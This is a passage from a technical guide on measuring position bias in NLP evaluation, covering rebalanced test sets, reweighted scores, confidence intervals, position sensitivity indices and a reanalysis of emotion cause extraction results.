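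Changing only the test data lowers the score by 0.037. The swapping itself probably caused little of that drop, because it lowered the same type of ranker's score by only 0.006 on SQuAD, where the answers were already fairly evenly spread. Changing the training data as well recovers 0.020. An evaluator who changed both at once would have seen a drop of 0.017 and missed that the original model loses more than twice as much.

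Evaluators often skip testing on the original data after training on balanced data. *Yin and Yang* (2015) includes this test for yes/no questions about pictures. After ordinary training, the paper's own model and a model that wasn't given the picture scored almost the same on the original test set, 79.2% and 78.9%. After balanced training, the paper's model scored 72.8% and the other scored 60.8%, which is worse than the 68.7% it would have got by always answering "yes".

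Retraining on the full balanced set also changes the amount of training data. *Making the V in VQA Matter* separates the effect of balance from the effect of quantity by also training on a balanced set about the size of the original. The strongest model scored 54.2% on balanced test data after training on the original data, 56.1% after training on the same amount of balanced data, and 59.1% after training on the full balanced set. So more than half of the 4.9-point improvement came from having more data.

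Subsampling has the opposite problem of leaving less data to train on. Ko and colleagues checked how much this matters for BERT, which reached an F1 of 37.5 when trained only on examples with first-sentence answers. Training on a random sample of the same size, about a third of the data, lowered its F1 from 88.6 to 85.1, so the lack of data explains very little of the low score. The equivalent control for the balanced ECE set would be 779 causes drawn at random from the benchmark, about 424 of them at −1. Ding and Kejriwal report no such control. They write only that they "re-evaluated" the networks on the new sets, so it is unclear what data they trained them on.

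Equal counts in the training data don't guarantee a neutral model, either. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) varied the share of training examples for which a shortcut fails. For the answer-position shortcut, models did equally well on questions where it works and questions where it fails when that share was 70%, not 50%. Skewed validation data can also bring the skew back, because researchers use that data to tune a model's settings, and settings that exploit the skew score higher on it. Xing and colleagues tuned their settings on a balanced sample.

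Rebalancing only the test set is the right place to start, because it tests the model that people use. Retraining is worthwhile when the evaluator wants to know how well the design could perform with better data.

### Choosing the target mixture

Every balanced score assumes a target mixture, whether the evaluator reaches it by subsampling or by weighting. Equal shares sound neutral, but the result depends on how the evaluator divides up the positions. Suppose a model finds 80% of the causes at −1, 70% of those at 0 and 40% of those everywhere else:

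| Target mixture | Score |
|---|---|
| Original ECE benchmark | 68.9% |
| Equal shares for the four main positions | 57.5% |
| Equal shares for six strata, with the distant positions merged | 51.7% |
| Equal shares for all 18 positions in use | 43.9% |
| 85% at 0 and 15% at −1 | 71.5% |

Giving all 18 positions equal shares is hard to defend, because the one cause at −10 would count as much as all 1,180 causes at −1. The four-position and six-stratum versions are both reasonable, but they differ by almost six points.

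Equal shares of each answer position suit an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can find the answer wherever it lies. Someone choosing a model for a particular job needs the shares they expect in use. Xing and colleagues consider it "completely fine" for a summarizer to learn a position skew if its future documents will have the same skew. The shares in the last row of the table resemble those in the older Chinese corpus, and the model would do better with them than on the original benchmark. Estimating the shares for a new source requires labeling the answer positions in a sample of its documents.

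In most cases the evaluator should report scores under several mixtures: the original, one with equal shares for all strata that have enough examples to score, and, if there is a specific use in mind, the mixture expected in that use. Publishing the stratum scores as well lets readers apply their own mixture. The evaluator should fix the mixtures before looking at any scores, since in this example the choice alone can move the result by almost 28 points.

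## Score each stratum and compute the reweighted average

Once every test example has a recorded position, the evaluator can calculate the model's score on any target mixture from a single run. To do this, the evaluator scores each stratum separately and then averages the scores, weighting each by its share of the target mixture.

### The original score, the reweighted score and the drop

Let $a_k$ be the model's accuracy on the examples at position *k*, $p_k$ the share of the test set at that position, and $q_k$ the share in the target mixture. If the evaluator doesn't retrain the model in between, then

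$$A_{\text{original}} = \sum_k p_k a_k, \qquad A_{\text{reweighted}} = \sum_k q_k a_k, \qquad \text{drop} = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,a_k$$

Reweighting combines the stratum scores into one number on the same scale as the published result. It adds no information about the model, because the stratum scores already determine all three numbers.

The drop can miss large differences in accuracy between positions. Suppose a model finds 60% of the causes at −1, 60% at 0, 90% at −2 and 32% at +1. On the four main positions of the ECE benchmark, it scores 60.4% with the original shares and 60.5% with equal shares, so there is no drop even though accuracy varies by 58 points. With equal target shares over *K* positions, the drop is *K* times the covariance between $p_k$ and $a_k$, so it reflects only differences in accuracy that correlate with how common the positions are. The drop therefore measures how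 much the skew inflates the score, not how much position matters to the model.

The gap between the best and worst positions does put a ceiling on the drop:

$$|\text{drop}| \le \left(\max_k a_k - \min_k a_k\right) \times \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

The last factor is the fraction of examples that would have to change position to turn one mixture into the other. It is 33% when the four main ECE positions are rebalanced to equal shares, and 16% for SQuAD, using the sentence shares from Ko and colleagues' count. A 10-point gap between positions could therefore lower the score by up to 3.3 points on the ECE benchmark and up to 1.6 on SQuAD.

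### Weights and effective sample size

Weighting each example by $w_k = q_k/p_k$ gives the same reweighted score. Ding and Kejriwal tested on a random tenth of the ECE benchmark at a time. Each tenth holds about 217 causes, 203 of them at the four main positions. In the table below, the cause counts follow from the benchmark, the weights assume equal target shares, and the results are invented for illustration.

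| Position | Causes | Weight | Found by the model (invented) | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 118 | 0.43 | 100 | 84.7% |
| 0 | 51 | 1.00 | 39 | 76.5% |
| −2 | 18 | 2.82 | 9 | 50.0% |
| +1 | 16 | 3.17 | 6 | 37.5% |

The model finds 154 of the 203 causes, so its original score is 75.9%. Its equal-share score, the plain average of the four accuracies, is 62.2%, which is 13.7 points lower. By comparison, a predictor that always marked −1 would drop 33 points, from 58.1% to 25%.

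The reweighted score is much less certain than the original one. Its variance is

$$\text{Var}(A_{\text{reweighted}}) = \sum_k q_k^2\,\frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of test examples at position *k*. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and an approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for language model tests in general. This gives 62.2% ± 8.9 for the reweighted score. Replacing $q_k$ with $p_k$ gives 75.9% ± 5.5 for the original. The 34 causes at −2 and +1 contribute 86% of the reweighted score's variance. (The formula is shaky for groups this small, and it fails outright for a stratum where the model gets everything right, because it then gives a variance of zero.)

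The effective sample size expresses the same loss as a number of examples:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_k q_k^2/n_k}$$

The first form sums over examples and the second over positions. For the test fold,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{16}{\frac{1}{118} + \frac{1}{51} + \frac{1}{18} + \frac{1}{16}} \approx 109$$

So the 203 weighted causes are about as informative as 109 equally weighted ones. Subsampling every position to 16 causes would leave only 64 and widen the margin from 8.9 points to 10.9. Weighting can't do worse than subsampling here. With equal target shares, the weighted sample's effective size is *K* times the harmonic mean of the stratum sizes, while subsampling leaves *K* times the smallest stratum. The harmonic mean is never below the smallest value.

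The effective size also can't exceed $K^2$ times the size of the smallest stratum, or 256 here, however many causes the evaluator adds at the other positions. Labeling 60 more causes at −1 would raise the effective size from 109 to 112, while labeling 30 more at each of −2 and +1 would raise it to 226.

If new labels are too expensive, the evaluator can split the benchmark into ten folds, test on each in turn, and pool the predictions. Every cause then gets one prediction from a model that did not train on it, and the effective size rises to about 1,090. The result describes ten models with slightly different training data, which is usually close enough. Ding and Kejriwal's 25 random splits don't cover the benchmark as evenly. Their test sets contain about 5,400 causes in total, but the benchmark has only 2,167, so many documents appear several times and others may not appear at all.

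### An interval for the drop

In the invented example, the interval for the original score runs from 70.3% to 81.4% and the one for the reweighted score from 53.3% to 71.1%. They overlap slightly, and a reader might conclude that the drop could be noise. But both scores come from the same predictions, so their errors partly cancel. The correct variance uses the differences between the shares:

$$\text{Var}(\text{drop}) = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2\,\frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k}$$

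The drop is then 13.7 points ± 5.9, clearly above zero. Treating the two scores as independent would have given ± 10.5.

Taking $p_k$ from the whole benchmark can also spoil these intervals when the test fold has somewhat different shares. If a fold contained 22 causes at +1 instead of 16, the benchmark's weights would give that position about a third of the total weight instead of a quarter. Averaging within each stratum before applying $q_k$ avoids the problem.

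Counting related questions as independent can make the standard error too small. When several questions share a passage, a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller measured the effect on Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the standard error was three times as large once he allowed for the shared passages. On RACE-H, with just over three questions per passage, it was only 10% larger.

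### Why F1 needs different treatment

The reweighting formulas apply to any score that is an average over examples, such as accuracy or SQuAD's F1, which is the mean of each question's word-overlap score. They do not apply to the ECE benchmark's F1, because it is calculated from counts summed over the whole test set rather than averaged over documents.

Averaging the F1 scores of the strata can be badly off. Suppose two strata have 100 causes each. In the first, the model marks 100 clauses and 90 are right, so its F1 is 0.90. In the second it marks only 20 clauses and 10 are right, for an F1 of 0.17. The average is 0.53. Over the two strata together, the model has 100 correct marks out of 120, against 200 true causes, which gives

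$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 100}{120 + 200} = 0.625$$

This pooled F1 is also an average of the stratum F1s, but each stratum's weight is the number of clauses the model marks in it plus the number of causes it contains. Marking few clauses in a stratum therefore reduces that stratum's influence. An unweighted average of the stratum F1s removes this effect but gives a number that no actual test set would yield.

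The better method is to weight the counts and divide last. With TP for correct marks, FP for wrong marks and FN for missed causes,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\sum_k w_k\,\text{TP}_k}{2\sum_k w_k\,\text{TP}_k + \sum_k w_k\,\text{FP}_k + \sum_k w_k\,\text{FN}_k}$$

Correct marks and misses count toward the position of the true cause. A wrong mark could count toward either that position or the position of the clause the model marked, and the choice affects the result. Suppose the model in the invented example marks one clause in each of 203 single-cause documents. Of its 49 wrong marks, 24 fall at −1, 17 at 0, 4 at −2 and 4 at +1. If each wrong mark takes the weight of its document's true cause, precision, recall and F1 are all 62.2%. If it takes the weight of the marked clause, precision rises to 71.1% and F1 to 66.4%.

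The second rule gives too high a score because it weights wrong marks at −1 by only 0.43. A model that favours the dominant position makes these errors, so the rule discounts the behaviour the evaluator is looking for. The first rule gives the result expected from a real balanced set, where including a document means including all its marks, right or wrong. That rule needs a convention for documents with causes at two positions, such as averaging the two weights, unless the evaluator has already set those documents aside.

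The variance formula does not cover this F1. The evaluator can instead bootstrap an interval by resampling documents with replacement within each stratum, recalculating the weighted F1 for each of about a thousand resamples, and taking the middle 95% of the results. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for ordinary averages but makes an exception for complicated estimators, which could reasonably include a ratio of weighted sums like this F1.

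### Two summaries of the stratum scores

Some researchers summarise the stratum scores without choosing a target mixture. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, use the maximum minus the minimum. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval*, proposed the position sensitivity index, or PSI:

$$\text{gap} = \max_k a_k - \min_k a_k, \qquad \text{PSI} = 1 - \frac{\min_k a_k}{\max_k a_k}$$

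In the invented example, the gap is 47.2 points and the PSI is 0.56, so the model loses 56% of its best accuracy at its worst position. Yu and colleagues prefer the PSI to a standard deviation because they care about the worst case. You can't tell from the gap or the PSI which position the model favours.

The PSI also doesn't measure overall performance. A model that scores 80% and 60% has the same PSI as one that scores 8% and 6%. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, two retrievers trained on evenly spread queries had almost the same PSI, 0.080 for the one built on GPT-2-medium and 0.082 for the one built on ModernBERT-large, but the ModernBERT-large retriever's average score was about twice as high (0.557 against 0.283).

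Noise inflates both measures, because the highest score is likely to have benefited from good luck and the lowest to have suffered from bad luck. For equal-sized independent groups with the same true accuracy *a*, the average gap from chance alone is roughly

$$d_2(K)\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

where *n* is the size of each group and $d_2(K)$ is the average range of *K* draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations. Quality engineers have long used this constant, and the table in Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* puts it at 2.326 for five groups. Five groups of 500 questions at 70% accuracy each have a standard error of 2.05 points, so their scores will differ by 4.8 points on average with no position bias at all.

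| Groups | Examples in each | True accuracy everywhere | Average gap from noise | PSI from noise (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10,000 | 70% | 1.2 points | 0.02 |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 4.8 points | 0.07 |
| 5 | 500 | 20% | 4.2 points | 0.19 |
| 4 | 16 | 70% | 23.6 points | 0.29 |

The last row matches the ECE test fold after subsampling to 16 causes per position. The two middle rows show why comparing a weak model's PSI with a strong model's is risky. The noise in points is about the same for both, but the weak model's PSI divides it by a much smaller score.

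Dividing the same data into more groups makes the problem worse. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 groups and found that every common measure of the differences between groups was too high, and that the error grew with the number of groups. *PosIR* calculates its PSI over 20 position bins within each of four length ranges. It has about 42,000 queries per language, or roughly 530 per bin. If each language's queries are pooled and individual query scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 around a mean of 0.7, noise alone would produce a PSI of about 0.09. The lowest values *PosIR* reports for short documents are between 0.10 and 0.14, so they may contain very little real bias.

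Reusing the same questions in every group reduces the noise, because a hard question lowers every group's score. If a model's results on the same question at two positions have correlation *ρ*, the average gap is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For five positions and 500 questions, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the gap from 4.8 points to 2.1. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers also reduces the noise. For a coding test with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates the standard error of a comparison on the same questions at about 4 points, or 1 to 2 points with averaging.

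Li and colleagues used 500 questions per language and placed the document containing the answer at five different positions among 20. In English, seven of their eight models had gaps between 2.1 and 3.5 points. At around 70% accuracy, gaps of that size could occur without any position bias, so ranking the models by them would be a mistake. The paper's multiple-choice results are more reliable because they use about 14,000 questions, and noise would account for less than one point. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had a gap of 56.9 points when its prompt included five worked examples.

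Lum and colleagues' remedy is to measure the variance between groups and subtract the average sampling variance:

$$\widehat{V} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (a_k - \bar a)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k}$$

In the invented ECE example, this lowers the standard deviation between positions from 22.1 points to 20.2, so most of the variation remains. An ordinary bootstrap doesn't work for this estimate because resampling adds more noise. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true accuracy, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the corrected variance never contained the true value, zero. Also subtracting the noise that resampling adds raised the coverage to more than 99%.

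A simpler check works for unequal strata and for any summary measure. The evaluator shuffles the position labels among the examples, recalculates the gap, and repeats this many times to see how large a gap arises by chance. Alternatively, the evaluator can choose a comparison in advance, such as accuracy at position −1 minus accuracy at all other positions. Noise doesn't push this difference upwards, because the positions are chosen without using the scores. The same is true of the drop, because its coefficients $p_k - q_k$ are fixed before the model runs.

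### A real case from search

Zeng and colleagues' paper is the published version of *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*, and its two datasets have become standard tests of position bias in search. SQuAD-PosQ is the set of about 93,000 SQuAD questions sorted by where the answer starts, and FineWeb-PosQ is the set of questions that a model wrote about thirds of web passages. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of FineWeb-PosQ with 25,775 questions about 13,902 passages.

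Yu and colleagues report that the results depend on the type of search system. Embedding models, which compress each passage into a vector before they see the query, do worse when the answer comes later. So do ColBERT-style models, which keep a separate vector for each word piece. The keyword method BM25, which counts query words wherever they occur, stays steady, as do rerankers that read the query and the passage together. This steadiness makes it less likely that questions with late answers are simply harder, since harder questions should have hurt every system. Yu and colleagues used rerankers as their three checking models because they stayed steady.

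Noise is a minor concern with datasets this large. SQuAD-PosQ has four to five questions per passage, closer to RACE-H than to DROP. On FineWeb-PosQ, the scores of three equal groups would differ by less than a point by chance.

Michail and colleagues tried to make embedding models less sensitive to position without retraining them. The table shows their results on FineWeb-PosQ for gte-multilingual-base, which has 305 million parameters. The scores are nDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 100, and are higher when the right passage is nearer the top of the first ten results. One alternative splits each passage into segments and averages their vectors. The other adjusts the model's attention so that later text contributes more to the vector. The last two columns show reweighted averages of the published scores. The first weights beginning, middle and end equally, and the second weights them by their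 shares (70%, 13% and 17%) among the queries that passed Yu and colleagues' checks.

| Method | Beginning | Middle | End | PSI | Equal shares | 70/13/17 shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 87.16 | 78.01 | 72.23 | 0.171 | 79.1 | 83.4 |
| Average of segment vectors | 76.88 | 78.83 | 74.65 | 0.053 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| Adjusted attention | 82.68 | 81.22 | 77.73 | 0.060 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

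Averaging the segments gives the best PSI, but mostly because it lowers the score at the beginning by 10 points. It raises the score at the end by only 2.4 points. Adjusting the attention achieves nearly the same PSI and raises the end score by 5.5 points. Michail and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is higher for adjusting the attention (80.49) than for averaging the segments (76.75).

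The unmodified model has the highest PSI of the three but is still the best choice for a collection where 70% of queries concern the opening. It scores 1.8 points higher than the adjusted version on that mixture and 1.4 points lower when all positions have equal shares.

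## Test sets that contain a single position

Ding and Kejriwal extracted single-position sets from the ECE benchmark and reported near-perfect scores on them for three neural networks. The networks were almost certainly retrained on each set, which makes the scores much weaker evidence of position bias than they seem.

### Near-perfect scores in emotion cause extraction

All three networks take each clause's distance from the emotion clause as an input. PAE, introduced by Ding, He and colleagues, combines that distance with the clause's text. PAE-DGL, from the same paper, also uses its predicted labels for other clauses. RTHN adds a transformer layer that compares the clauses with one another. The table gives their recall and F1 in percent.

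| Causes in the set | PAE recall | PAE-DGL recall | RTHN recall | PAE F1 | PAE-DGL F1 | RTHN F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 67.94 | 69.70 | 75.93 | 68.36 | 72.14 | 76.15 |
| Only −1 | 96.51 | 96.51 | 95.42 | 98.19 | 98.19 | 96.77 |
| Only 0 | 98.85 | 98.85 | 97.68 | 99.41 | 99.41 | 98.25 |
| Only +1 | 93.41 | 93.41 | 93.33 | 96.51 | 96.21 | 95.05 |
| Only −2 | 83.96 | 83.97 | 91.44 | 90.50 | 90.61 | 92.67 |

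Suppose these were scores for PAE as trained on the original benchmark, with its test documents sorted by position. Its overall recall would then be the average of its recalls at each position, weighted by their shares. Even if it found no causes outside the four main positions, that average would be

$$0.5445 \times 0.9651 + 0.2358 \times 0.9885 + 0.0747 \times 0.9341 + 0.0812 \times 0.8396 \approx 0.897$$

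PAE's reported recall is 0.679. The same calculation gives a recall of at least 0.897 for PAE-DGL and 0.894 for RTHN, but their reported recalls are 0.697 and 0.759. Documents with several causes can't account for the whole gap. They contain 121 causes, and if PAE missed all of them, its recall would still be about 0.84.

PAE's precision rules out another possible explanation, that Ding and Kejriwal scored the original PAE on whole strata, including documents it had trained on. On the sets for −1, 0 and +1, its precision is 1.0, so it made no wrong marks. On the original benchmark, 31% of its marks are wrong, or about 660 wrong marks if the test results are scaled up to all 2,105 documents. If whole strata had been scored, all of those wrong marks would have to fall in documents with no cause at −1, 0 or +1, but there are at most 314 such documents, and PAE marks only about one clause per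 document.

So the single-position scores came from different networks than the original scores. Ding and Kejriwal write that they extracted the sets as "independent 'datasets'", which is consistent with training a new network on each.

If every document has a cause at −1, a network trained that way can mark −1 every time and always be right. It misses only second causes elsewhere in the same document. This rule gives a precision of exactly 1 and a recall slightly below 1, as PAE does at three positions. PAE and PAE-DGL also have the same recall to four digits at −1, 0 and +1. Two different networks would be unlikely to agree so exactly if their predictions depended on the text.

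The number of second causes can be estimated from the recalls. In the test set for position −1, marking −1 finds 1,180 causes, or 96.51% of the total, so the documents contain about 43 others. The same calculation gives 6 others in the test set for 0, 11 for +1 and about 33 for −2. The benchmark's 59 documents with several causes could supply them all. If most of the 33 lie at −1, discarding 85% of the causes at −1 should also remove about 28 causes at −2, and Ding and Kejriwal's balanced set has 29 fewer causes at −2 than the original benchmark.

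Ding and Kejriwal conclude that the models "make a great use of relative position information". The retrained networks probably did, but their scores show only that these designs can learn a position rule when it always holds in the training data. The scores don't measure how much the same designs depend on position after training on mixed data. A network that understood every story would also score close to 100% on these sets.

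### Scoring one model on every stratum

The informative version is to train the model once, on the original data, and then sort its test predictions by position, as Bao and colleagues did for their two groups. PAE's overall recall of 67.9% could mean that it finds 68% of causes at every position, or that it finds 96.5% at position −1 and only 34% elsewhere. Only the second would suggest that PAE relies heavily on position, and Ding and Kejriwal don't publish the scores by position that would show which is true.

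Evaluators can often test large language models without training them first. Li and colleagues made four versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, each with every correct answer at a different letter, and scored existing models on all four. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies the same idea to reward models, which grade other models' answers, and finds that every model tested is more accurate when the correct answer is in some positions than in others. Each of these test sets also contains a single position, but a difference in accuracy between them is informative because the model had no chance to adapt to each one.

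*Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) reports this kind of result for models that answer questions about images. It divides a model's accuracy at its worst position by its accuracy at its best, which equals 1 minus the PSI. The ratio was between 0.33 and 0.67 for the LLaVA models, which always did best when the correct answer came first, and at least 0.85 for the Qwen models. All the ratios would probably have been close to 1 if the researchers had retrained each model on each position.

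### Intervals for small strata

Stratum scores are often based on very few examples. A test fold of the ECE benchmark has about 18 causes at −2. If a model finds 15 of them, its recall is 83.3%, and the usual formula (1.96 standard errors either way) gives an interval from 66% to 101%, although recall can't exceed 100%. For a perfect score, the same formula would give an interval of zero width.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For an observed accuracy $\hat a$ on *n* examples, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

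$$\frac{\hat a + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The centre of the interval is the accuracy the model would have with about four extra examples, two right and two wrong. For 15 out of 18, the interval runs from 0.61 to 0.94, so the model could be very good at position −2 or rather poor. Anglin (2026) points out in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that for recall, *n* is the number of true causes, not the number of clauses or documents. For precision, *n* is the number of clauses the model marked.

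Recent guidance recommends Wilson or similar intervals for small evaluations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. Wilson and simple Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95%. The paper also recommends treating each sub-task of a large benchmark separately, and the same reasoning applies to strata, such as the small −2 stratum in a benchmark with 2,167 causes.

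Sources agree less on how small a stratum can be. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes the Wilson interval as close to its stated coverage with as few as three trials. The statistics package that Arawjo introduces in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no results for fewer than 15 examples. Both positions are defensible, because an interval can have accurate coverage and still be too wide to be useful. A model that gets three out of three has a Wilson interval from 0.44 to 1. In *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025), a perfect score on seven questions has an interval from 0.646 to 1. A test fold would also have about seven causes from +2 onwards.

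Wilson intervals don't apply to F1, and the ordinary bootstrap gives unreliable intervals for F1 in small strata. When Anglin simulated samples of 30 to 100 texts, a tenth of them positive, the bootstrap's 95% intervals rarely contained the true value as much as 90% of the time. Adding one imaginary example to each of the four outcomes (true and false positives, true and false negatives) before resampling raised this coverage to about 95% in nearly all cases.

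### Repeated splits reuse the same documents

Testing on many random splits does not make up for a small stratum, because the splits reuse the same examples. Over 25 splits like those behind Ding and Kejriwal's baseline, causes at position −2 would appear in the test sets about 440 times, but there are only 176 of them, and each has a 7% chance of never appearing. At 83% recall, treating the 440 results as independent would give a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which is too small, since even testing all 176 once would give about 5.5.

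Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, write the variance of the average over *K* random splits as

$$\text{Var}(\bar A_K) = \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single split's score and $\tau$ is the covariance between two splits, which exists because they reuse the same data. More splits shrink the first term towards zero but leave $\tau$ in place. A common approximation sets $\tau$ to $\sigma^2$ times the fraction of data used for testing. With a tenth held out each time, 25 splits are then worth a single test on about 130 causes at −2. Ten-fold testing gets the full 176 from fewer training runs. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, prove the general version: folds give the lowest variance, to a first approximation, because every document counts equally, while random splits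 add noise of their own.

Eve and colleagues found, however, that repeating the splits helps more than the approximation predicts, especially for networks whose mistakes change from one training run to the next. Under the approximation, when a fifth of the data is held out, no number of splits can be worth more than a test set five times as large. In their experiments on real data, 20 splits were worth a test set up to 11 times as large. Repeating the splits averages out random differences between training runs, but it can't show how the model would do on −2 documents that nobody has collected.

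*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 studies that compared models using cross-validation and found that 97% used tests that treat the folds as independent. In simulations where neither model was better, the two most common tests produced a significant difference 19% of the time with ten folds, instead of the intended 5%, and 77% of the time when the ten folds were repeated 30 times.

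### Getting more from a small stratum

Pooling the predictions from ten folds is the easiest improvement. If the models find 147 of the 176 causes at −2, the Wilson interval narrows to between 0.77 and 0.88. This interval is somewhat too narrow for claims about how the design would perform with new training data. With a language model that needs no further training, the evaluator can skip the folds and test on all 176 causes.

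To determine which of two models does better at −2, the evaluator should compare them cause by cause. Suppose both find 115 of the 176 causes, model A alone finds another 26, and model B alone finds another 8, giving recalls of 80.1% and 69.9%. Treating the results as separate samples gives a difference of 10.2 points ± 9.0, while pairing them by cause reduces the margin to ± 6.3. McNemar's test uses only the 34 causes on which the models disagree. A fair coin would split them 26 to 8 or more unevenly 0.3% of the time. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses this exact binomial version of the test because its smaller subsets have few disagreements. For the interval around the difference, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price method, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction and here gives 3.7 to 16.5 points.

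Pairing doesn't help when comparing one model's accuracy at −1 with its accuracy at −2, because the two strata contain different causes. The number of examples needed then depends on both strata. If the dominant stratum has $n_1$ examples and accuracy $a_1$, the rare stratum needs

$$n_2 = \frac{a_2(1-a_2)}{\left(\dfrac{a_1-a_2}{2.80}\right)^2 - \dfrac{a_1(1-a_1)}{n_1}}$$

examples for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to $a_2$ at the 5% significance level. (The 2.80 is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance.) The table assumes 80% accuracy in the dominant stratum and rounds up to the next ten.

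| Drop to detect | Rare stratum, if the dominant one has 118 examples | Rare stratum, if the dominant one has 1,180 | Each stratum, if both are the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Impossible | 1,030 | 1,100 |
| 10 points | Impossible | 190 | 300 |
| 20 points | 70 | 50 | 80 |

The first column describes a single test fold of the ECE benchmark. The score at −1 is so noisy in a single fold that no number of examples at −2 would make a 10-point drop reliably detectable. The second column describes all ten folds pooled. The 176 causes at −2 and the 162 at +1 are slightly too few to detect a 10-point drop reliably. Merging −2 with all earlier positions gives 245 causes, and merging +1 with all later positions gives 231, which is enough in both cases. However, a merged score would not show that a model does well at −2 but badly at −5. A 5-point drop cannot be detected reliably at any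 position in this benchmark, even at 0, which has 511 causes.

Beyond that, the evaluator has to collect more examples, preferably from many different sources. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small language model on maths problems generated from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to another. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2. The standard correction divides the number of examples by

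$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of examples per source and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same source. Qiu estimates $\rho$ at 0.74 for these templates, so 100 problems from ten templates are worth about 13 independent ones. The correlation was only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository, so sharing a source that broad costs much less. An evaluator who fills out the +1 stratum by having a language model rewrite the same few news stories is probably closer to the templates. Ten new stories would be worth more than ten versions of one.

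## What rebalancing showed in emotion cause extraction

In 2020, Ding and Kejriwal tested three neural networks on their balanced version of the ECE benchmark, and F1 fell by 22 to 31 points. They concluded that position, not the meaning of the text, "primarily contributes to high accuracy". Their results show that the networks relied heavily on position. But the networks also used the text, and part of the fall probably had other causes.

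### The 2020 experiment

The networks are the same three as in the single-position tests: PAE, PAE-DGL and RTHN. They date from 2019 and use both the text of each clause and its distance from the emotion clause.

| | F1, original | F1, balanced | Drop | Lead over baseline, original | Lead over baseline, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAE | 68.4 | 38.5 | 29.9 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| PAE-DGL | 72.1 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 17.8 | 16.9 |
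| RTHN | 76.2 | 54.5 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 30.4 |
| Position-only baseline | 54.3 | 24.0 | 30.3 | | |

The three networks lost 27.6 points on average, or 38% of their original scores. The paper's introduction gives the average decrease as 18%, which matches neither figure. Precision fell by 18.4 points on average, so Ding and Kejriwal may have averaged the wrong column.

On the balanced set, all three networks had a precision of about 55%, but recall was 31% for PAE, 33% for PAE-DGL and 55% for RTHN. On the original data each network marked nearly as many clauses as there were causes. On the balanced set RTHN still did, but PAE marked only 56 clauses for every 100 causes and PAE-DGL only 59.

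Ding and Kejriwal infer that RTHN depends less on position than the other two. That may be right, but the clauses PAE marked were as likely to be causes as those RTHN marked. PAE just marked fewer. Making PAE mark its highest-scoring clause in every document would show whether it could no longer find causes or was only scoring them too low to mark them.

In the graded series, F1 fell steadily for all three networks as the share of causes at −1 fell. The scores of PAE and PAE-DGL followed the share more closely than RTHN's did. The sets also shrink at every step. Across the original benchmark and the four graded sets, the correlation between the number of causes and the share at −1 is 0.98, so the apparent dose–response trend would look much the same if set size were responsible.

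### How much of the score came from position

The position-only baseline lost 30 points too. If the networks had been getting their scores from position alone, their lead over this baseline should have been close to zero on both datasets. PAE and PAE-DGL instead kept leads of 14 to 18 points, and RTHN's lead grew from 22 points to 30. (Measured against the constant guess's expected scores, 55.2 and 22.4, all three leads grew.)

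A steady lead doesn't mean that nothing else changed, though. On the balanced set the baseline leaves far more causes unfound, so a 14-point lead is a smaller share of what there was to gain. A simple model makes the comparison fairer. Suppose that a network finds a fraction *t* of the causes from the text and guesses the rest by position, with success rate *b*. Treating F1 as if it were accuracy,

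$$F = t + (1-t)\,b, \qquad t = \frac{F-b}{1-b}$$

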